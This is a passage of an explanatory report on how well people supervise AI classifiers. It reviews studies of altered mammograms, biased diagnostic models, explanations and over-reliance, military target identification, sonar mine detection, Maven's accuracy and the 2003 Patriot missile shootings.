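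The researchers tested mammograms altered to show signs of cancer that the patient did not have, or to hide signs of cancer that she did have. The altered images misled a classifier in 69% of the cases it had originally diagnosed correctly. These mistakes do not fit the definition of an inhuman error, because a person looking at the same image might well make the same wrong diagnosis. To catch the mistake, someone must notice that the image is not authentic or have other evidence about the patient.

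Five breast-imaging specialists judged whether 436 mammograms, half of them altered, were real. They then studied 100 examples, each showing an authentic image, its altered version and the difference between them side by side, with no further guidance. Afterwards they judged 440 new images. In the table, an authentic image is doubted if the radiologist called it fake or was unsure.

| Years of experience | Altered images caught, before training | Authentic images doubted, before | Altered images caught, after training | Authentic images doubted, after |
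|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

Before training, the five radiologists each caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and those with more experience did not catch more. Taking longer did not help either, since the two who spent the most time were less accurate than the other three.

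Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced radiologists recognize altered images with little or no drawback. Their figures clearly support this for only one of the four, whose overall accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. The radiologist with 13 years of experience caught more altered images, but she also came to doubt half the authentic ones, and her overall accuracy fell from 58% to 57%. The least experienced radiologist's accuracy fell from 53% to 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

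False alarms would matter more in a hospital, where altered images are presumably rare. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, even the best of these radiologists would wrongly flag about 60 authentic images per 1,000 and still have a 29% chance of missing the altered one. Zhou and colleagues consider these false alarms tolerable because a hospital can re-examine the flagged images.

In some ways, the experiment probably understates what a hospital could detect. The radiologists saw isolated images, without the earlier scans and medical records that might have contradicted them. But they knew that their task was to judge whether images were real. A radiologist at work is looking for disease and has no particular reason to question where an image came from.

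*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which Mickael Tordjman and colleagues gave 17 radiologists a mixture of real X-rays and ones that ChatGPT had generated. At first, the radiologists only rated the images' technical quality, without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% identified AI-generated images. Once the radiologists knew that some images were artificial, they told real from artificial with an average accuracy of 75%.

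Individual accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92% and was again unrelated to years of experience. These X-rays were entirely artificial and were not designed to mislead a classifier, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those for the altered mammograms. Tordjman and colleagues recommend attaching a cryptographic signature to each X-ray when a technologist takes it. A hospital could then check whether an image is authentic without relying on anyone to notice changes.

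## Explanations that raise agreement with wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* that a faulty program made clinicians much less accurate, even though, unlike the radiologists who looked for altered mammograms, they could compare its advice with independent evidence such as symptoms and laboratory results. Heatmaps that marked something irrelevant should also have made the program's mistakes easier to notice.

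### Clinicians advised by a biased program

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For every patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. Two cases came without advice, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. In six cases, they saw an AI model's ratings, and in the last, a hypothetical colleague's opinion. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

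Some ratings came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and the rest came from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps for biased models marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

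Without advice, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from there.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased ratings alone lowered clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, a net loss of roughly one in six of the judgements they would otherwise have got right. Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points less with heatmaps, but this difference was not statistically significant.

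Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the misplaced heatmaps were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them. She suggests that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician can recognize a bright patch over the bones as a warning only if they know that the patch marks what influenced the model and that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia.

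These errors had an inhuman cause, since no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from a patient's bones. The wrong diagnoses could still look reasonable, as the label "Shetland sheepdog" does on a photograph of a collie. The clinicians also had some reason to defer to advice, because they were wrong about a quarter of the time on their own.

The experiment was an online survey, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. They also decide on treatment, and other specialists might understand the heatmaps better. A smaller experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, tested specialists, but with a model that had not been deliberately biased. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI model's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with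 the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant.

### Trust, agreement and catching errors

Jabbour and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, so their results show that the advice changed people's decisions but don't show what people thought of the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, an observable behaviour. It uses "appropriate reliance" only for the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. People can trust a machine more, or agree with it more often, without getting better at catching its errors.

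Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some saw the formula. The formula used either two features or eight.

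The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also included one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, even though the occupant would have little use for them, so its price was far too high.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of seeing the formula |
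|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Better with the two-feature formula than in any other condition |
| Stated confidence that the model was right | Slightly higher in the first experiment, no significant difference in the second |
| Agreement with the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference |
| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment | Worse in the first, second and fourth experiments, no significant difference in the third |

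The second and third rows compare the two-feature formula with the eight-feature black box. In the first experiment, people reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the formula on a five-point scale, but they followed its prices no more closely on ordinary apartments. A researcher who used only a questionnaire could have wrongly concluded that the formula changed how people used the model on those apartments.

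The formula showed why the model overpriced certain apartments, and the researchers had used it to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. Yet seeing the formula made participants less likely to correct the error.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants in red text that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without this message, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, as before. With the message, both groups corrected the price more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

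The third experiment supports this. Participants estimated every price before they learned that a model existed, and those who later saw its formula did no worse than those who didn't. Having to judge each apartment on their own may have made them notice the extra bathrooms. The researchers recommend asking people for their own judgement first, and training a second model to warn them about unusual cases.

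The model's advice also affected people who never saw the formula. On ordinary apartments, everyone with access to the model made smaller errors than people without it. But on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people with the model made larger errors. They had lowered its price, but not by enough.

### When the machine is no better than the person

An explanation that only makes people agree with the machine more often will still raise their accuracy if the machine is more accurate than they are. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that in earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations, the machine alone would have done better than the person and machine together. They therefore chose questions on which their AI was about as accurate as people.

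The study tested 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that favoured the AI's answer, and in some versions also those that favoured the opposite answer. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument.

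On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing just the answers and confidence did in any task.

For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall figures obscure these effects by averaging them. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight.

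The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were conspicuous and that participants may have learned from them to rely on the AI less. But participants found out after every review whether they had been right, and supervisors often don't get such prompt feedback.

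People's opinions again poorly reflected their performance. On the beer reviews, 70% rated the AI's assistance useful when it came with expert-written explanations, compared with 57% when it came with only the AI's confidence. But the explanations did not make people significantly more accurate.

In the image experiments, too, showing people similar photographs made them accept more of a classifier's dog-breed labels, both right and wrong. This pattern is not universal. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that attempts to improve it helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Nearly all the studies tested novices.

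### Explanations that people barely read

A person might accept wrong advice because the explanation is persuasive, or because they have hardly looked at it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of both. Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final decision. In some conditions, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

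These participants were about as accurate as people tested in a laboratory, so they were not simply careless. The hidden instruction accompanied an easy case in which the AI agreed with them, and participants generally spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice. A supervisor who behaves like this will pay least attention to an explanation when the machine has made the same mistake they have.

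When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. People with no experience of AI became much easier to persuade when they saw written explanations, but they could barely tell good advice from bad. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers did not test the difference between these subgroups statistically, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

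### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that such disappointing results are predictable. They say an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the machine's answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the machine reached it.

Fok and Weld use a maze as one example. Suppose a program reports that there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the program's answer. If the program also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

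Highlighted text can have the same effect. When a program makes a mistake for a reason that sounds sensible, highlighting that reason makes the mistake more convincing, a problem Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong". For example, a program may say that a film review is positive and highlight praise for the special effects. This verifies very little, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. Readers can verify an answer when the highlighted text states it, as when a program says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia.

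Conversely, a person may reject a correct answer because the explanation shows that the model reached it for the wrong reason. This could happen with the chest X-rays whose heatmaps missed the tubes. Even when a person is right to suspect an answer, they still have to work out the correct one unaided, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study would have had to do if they had recognized the model's bias.

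Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the machine's advice. In all five where it did, the person and machine together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the image experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, the person and machine together did not outperform the better of the two. In the remaining three they did, but they had also done so without explanations.

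This division is neat enough to warrant some caution, because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. Requiring the person and machine together to outperform either alone is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could help a supervisor catch more errors without meeting it.

Their account does explain why a more faithful heatmap isn't necessarily more useful. A perfect record of how a classifier processed a photograph of a collie would not tell a supervisor whether the dog was a Shetland sheepdog, but photographs of both breeds might. Fok and Weld make a similar prediction about a program that has to name the nearest of three exits from a maze. They suggest that drawing the path to the exit it chose would not help much, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would. The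 earlier bird experiment fits this prediction, since people judged labels better when they saw examples of the five most likely species.

Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of over-reliance, which judges a decision by its outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and a machine 99.999%, a person who is unsure should accept the machine's answer, yet the usual definition would count this as over-reliance whenever the machine was wrong. They prefer to judge the decision by whether the machine was more likely to be right, given what the person knew. By that standard, clinicians who saw only the biased model's ratings may have acted reasonably. Those who were also shown a heatmap of the model focusing on bones had a reason to doubt it, provided they understood the heatmap.

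In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes and certify its performance, instead of explaining a black box to its users. Before any clinician saw a model's advice, such tests could reveal that it diagnosed pneumonia based on age, but a supervisor could not tell from them whether a particular output was wrong.

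### What checking costs

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test the related idea that people weigh the effort of checking a machine against the benefit of being right. They propose that if reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip the explanation and accept the machine's answer.

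In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance further, and so did paying people more for correct answers.

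Over-reliance therefore depends partly on circumstances that an organization can change. But a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. Checking a photograph of a bus labelled "ostrich" takes almost no effort even without an explanation, while checking the label on an X-ray may require years of training, and a heatmap does not reduce the training needed.

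Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by having them wait for the AI's explanation or record their own decision first. Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted both wrong and right advice less often under cognitive forcing. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a supervisor's preferences may be a bad basis for choosing an interface.

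### Evidence without a verdict

Recent work on language models is a harder test of the idea that people need evidence they can check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. They also built an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The checker was more accurate than people overall, so the researchers focused on 280 sentences where its confidence was low. It was right on 60.5% of these.

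Different groups saw different parts of the checker's output. The most useful combination was the search results and quotations, without the reasoning or the verdict:

| What people saw | People's accuracy when the checker was right | People's accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The improvement in the first column was statistically significant, but the one in the second was not. Evidence alone therefore showed no sign of doing harm when the checker was wrong, but it didn't clearly help people avoid the checker's errors either. If disagreeing with the checker counts as rejecting its verdict, the sensitivity score d′ rose from about 0.85 to 1.18, mostly because people disputed fewer correct verdicts.

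Adding the reasoning and the verdict had a stronger effect, whether the checker was right or wrong. People's accuracy rose to about 85% when it was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people with no assistance. A debate, in which one AI argument supported the sentence and another opposed it, neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

These results partly support Fok and Weld, since quotations give people something to check and not just a verdict to agree with. But Jain and colleagues judged whether the checker was wrong by its final verdict. The quotations it had found may still have been good, in which case people were using sound evidence that the checker had misinterpreted. An image classifier that misclassifies a photograph usually provides no such evidence apart from the photograph itself.

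The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, the unassisted accuracy of people from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. When the checker was unsure about a sentence, search results and quotations no longer improved their judgements. Seeing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. An interface that helps new supervisors may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

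Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a different form of help on a wider range of questions, including ones on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. When GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, was unsure of an answer, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

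With the model's suggestions, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by a non-significant 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. However, people did no worse on the model's errors than they had without help, so the suggestions mostly failed to help them there and did not clearly mislead them. The comparison rests on only 122 questions, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

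People tended to settle on the first answer shown and discount the second, even when the second was right. Seeing an alternative is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which answer is correct, and the participants were members of the public answering some questions written for experts. The model got roughly 31% of the full set of questions wrong. Fewer than a third of those, or 8.9% of the full set, were questions that most people got right.

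## Experiments on identifying targets with machine advice

People who identify military targets often have only seconds to decide, and the object may be far away or partly hidden. They may also have only two answers to choose from, such as friend or enemy, so a machine's wrong answer may not look absurd.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to features such as wing taper and tail shape.

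Participants began with five practice rounds, with clear pictures, no time limit and feedback on each answer. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After they answered, a supposed team member usually recommended an answer, and they could keep their own or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

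The advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, however it was described. Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving it. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, regardless of their accuracy, so if participants changed answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

This measure counts every change of answer, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so it shows how much people deferred to advice but not how often they accepted a mistake.

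Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. When the advice came from an AI, people with the lowest scores changed about 20% of their answers, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

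These differences are modest, and the estimate for the most knowledgeable people is based on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing fewer answers was also not necessarily better, because half of the advice was right. There is better evidence that knowledge helped people who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

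A human analyst changed more minds than an algorithm when both were well tested, but the algorithm changed more when both were still in testing.

A more basic problem is that most participants could hardly do the task, even with a clear picture and unlimited time. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had little basis for rejecting anyone's advice. Those who got every practice round right later changed 18% of their answers on an AI's advice, while those who got none right changed more than 25%.

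### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect that military personnel would do this task differently from the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who are training to become army officers, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

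The measure of over-reliance used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed to a wrong answer, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Changed to a wrong answer, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

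The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. Its margins of uncertainty, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, do not overlap.

These percentages understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it could mislead only people who had first answered correctly. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice changed the minds of about a third of the public who had been right and about a tenth of the cadets who had been. On the same assumption, people's own mistakes led to more wrong final answers than deferring to the advice did. For every 100 rounds with wrong advice, the public would have given about 48 wrong answers before the advice and 18 more after it, and the cadets 23 before and 8 more after.

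Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more resistant to wrong advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives this explanation little support, because neither background in AI nor practice score significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for both. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took the test three years later, all attended one American institution, and volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

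The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whether it was an algorithm or an analyst. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. Soldiers who base their trust in a system on what they have heard about it will trust it too much if that information is too favourable.

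The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of the easier rounds, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to accept because the advice was right in only about half of those rounds, so people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so it can't be used as a false-alarm rate and doesn't show that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice.

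These are the most direct results on future officers, but cadets are not experienced operators. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

The task also differs from supervising a classifier in ways that probably helped participants. They identified each aircraft before seeing the advice, which seems to have kept people from following the apartment-price model too closely. They also had to confirm or change every answer, whereas a person on the loop does not. The researchers invented the advice, so its mistakes did not come from a classifier. The experiment shows how readily people give up a correct identification, but not whether they would notice an inhuman error.

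### Mines in sonar images

Naval mine hunters search the seabed with sonar, which builds a picture from echoes, and can use a real classifier to label each object as a mine or something harmless. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), Richard and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help operators with this task. The operators classified sonar images with help ranging from none to a classifier's answer with a heatmap.

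The heatmaps slowed the operators without making their classifications more accurate, though about half of the operators still saw some use in them. An earlier version of the work, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, explains that the researchers measured correct classifications, false alarms and response time because all three matter in operations. Slower responses with no gain in accuracy would hinder a crew with a large area to search.

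The result agrees with Müller's review, which found that heatmaps usually did not help doctors classify medical images. In one experiment she reviewed, by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps made doctors faster at diagnosing an eye disease caused by diabetes. The doctors also became more accurate when the disease was present but less accurate when it was absent. Heatmaps may have made them more likely to diagnose the disease without making them better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones.

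Sonar matters here because its images are hard to read. A sonar image of a mine may look much like one of a rock. *Intensive resolution measurement with the SAMDIS*, by Burlet, Le Gall and colleagues, points out that an operator may have to rely on a few small details to identify a mine. A second look at a sonar image is therefore a weaker check than a second look at a photograph.

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 objects into mines and harmless objects and gets 50 wrong. An operator who judges each picture independently and is right 90% of the time will catch 45 of the errors and wrongly reject 95 of the correct labels. If the pictures are so unclear that the operator is right only 70% of the time, he or she will catch 35 of the errors and wrongly reject 285 correct labels, so nearly nine out of ten rejections will be mistaken.

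Independent evidence, such as an image from another angle or a diver's inspection, could solve this problem, but a heatmap cannot because it marks part of the same unclear image. The sonar that Burlet and colleagues tested records objects from several directions, which gives an operator more information than a single image does.

### Obvious errors and rare errors

Supervisors also learn from the mistakes they notice. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) had participants look for targets with help from an automated aid. For some participants, the aid erred only when the target was hard to find, while for others it also erred when the target was easy for people to find. The second group trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult cases, where they most needed help.

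It is reasonable to distrust a human colleague who misses an obvious target, since that person will probably miss a hidden one too. A classifier's errors follow human ideas of difficulty less closely, so a program that labels a bus "ostrich" may still identify a distant vehicle better than its supervisor. Glaring inhuman errors are therefore especially likely to make supervisors distrust a machine more than its overall accuracy warrants.

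A single failure can also outweigh many successes. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system with an aid that identified faults, and varied how long the aid worked before it failed. Failures changed people's trust in the aid, and how carefully they checked it, more than correct recommendations did. Monfort, a psychologist who worked with the US Army's night-vision researchers, tested unreliable augmented-reality displays and found that different types of error harmed different aspects of performance.

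If a supervisor's distrust makes them reject more labels of every kind, they will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. That might be acceptable if errors were common. When errors are rare, another effect makes people less likely to notice them.

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search pictures for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

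Professional training does not remove the effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers, and researchers have found it hard to reduce. People may miss some targets because they answer too quickly, in which case letting them correct their last answer could help. A person on the loop cannot make that correction once the time for a veto has passed.

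These experiments involved searching for an object, which is not quite the same task as checking a label. A supervisor whose screen marks the vehicle already knows where to look. But the supervisor still has to look, and has little reason to do so after a long run of correct labels.

With inhuman errors, a supervisor can be too trusting before noticing the first one and too suspicious afterward. Suppose a classifier correctly labels several hundred vehicles and then labels a bus "tank". Because errors are so rare, the supervisor may accept the label. But the mistake is so obvious that a supervisor who notices it may start rejecting correct labels too.

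Only errors that people notice can reduce their trust. A supervisor learns nothing from a wrong label if they accept it on an unclear sonar image, or if they make the same mistake as the classifier, such as taking a collie for a Shetland sheepdog. When such errors are rare, people become less watchful, and nothing restores their caution unless someone later tells them what the object was.

### Maven's reported accuracy

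How rare errors are depends on the system and the conditions. The best-known figures for a military system in use are for Maven, an American program that analyses images and other data to find possible targets. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. US forces have since used Maven in the war with Iran, but these figures are too old to be taken as a measure of the current system.

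These figures still allow a rough estimate of how many of Maven's errors analysts could have caught. If Maven and the analysts had separately identified the same 100 objects, Maven would have been wrong about 40 and the analysts about 16. Even if all 16 of the analysts' mistakes were among Maven's 40, the analysts would have been right about the other 24, or 60% of Maven's errors. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the analysts would have been right about 84% of Maven's errors. So an analyst with the same picture, and time to study it, could probably have recognized most of Maven's errors at that time.

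Repeating the calculation for bad weather would require knowing how well analysts did in the same conditions. Fog and darkness make pictures harder for people to read too, so the analysts' accuracy presumably fell. If so, they were least able to check Maven in the conditions where it made the most mistakes.

At 60% accuracy, errors are so common that an analyst would soon learn to expect them, so the rare-target effect doesn't matter much. Errors become rarer as a system improves, and people are more likely to miss rare errors, so supervisors who did well with an early version may catch a smaller share of a later version's errors.

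The number of people available to check also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that a US Army unit using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. Each person has many more outputs to review unless some of the time saved goes into checking.

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to which outputs need that time. Air Force Times also describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that in 2021 was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the results, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed unsuitable training data. An operator who checked only the low-confidence outputs would have missed most of its errors.

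The software can also miss a target, which leaves the operator with no output to check. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the same publication that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, who can reject false targets, but this doesn't reveal the ones the software missed. To find those, someone has to search the original images without waiting for the software to mark anything.

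## The Patriot missile shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after reporting them as missiles. Three airmen died. The Patriot crews saw only symbols on a radar screen, whereas participants in the aircraft-identification experiments could look at a picture before taking advice.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement (in the loop). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (on the loop). This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied the shootings at the Army's request.

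### How the Tornado met the rule for a missile

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar began tracking the aircraft.

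A radar can establish an object's height, speed and direction by measuring its position repeatedly. Patriot's computer compared this flight profile and other characteristics, including a failure to answer an electronic identification signal, with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Aircraft launch these missiles to destroy radars on the ground. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent.

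The screen then showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The crew sent an identification signal, got no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at a track that met all the criteria.

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes the descent as much steeper than a normal landing. The British board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. Both can be true if the published approach was steep. The board also concluded that the aircraft might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

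### What the crew could have checked

The identification signal is part of a system called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". A ground unit sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically with a code. An answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't answer could be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. The table lists the other information the crew had.

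| Possible check | Situation that night |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not answer |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | All coalition aircraft used it, but the battery had no codes loaded |
| Battalion headquarters | The crew could reach it only by radio, through a neighbouring battery |
| Wider picture of the airspace | Unavailable, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
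| Waiting to see what the object did | The system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed |

The Tornado's encrypted IFF worked when ground staff checked it before the engines started. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight, although the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for returning without IFF but no way of knowing they needed it.

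The board counted the battery's missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. Having the codes might have made no difference, however, because a power failure that disabled the whole IFF system would have prevented a reply in either mode. The wider picture of the airspace would have been more useful because it did not depend on the Tornado's equipment. The board thought the crew would have been more likely, with that picture, to identify the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, observed that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

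According to the British board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds but does not explain it. The board's estimate is better supported because it had the Tornado's flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Even if the crew had a full minute, waiting would have seemed dangerous because they believed a missile was approaching. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

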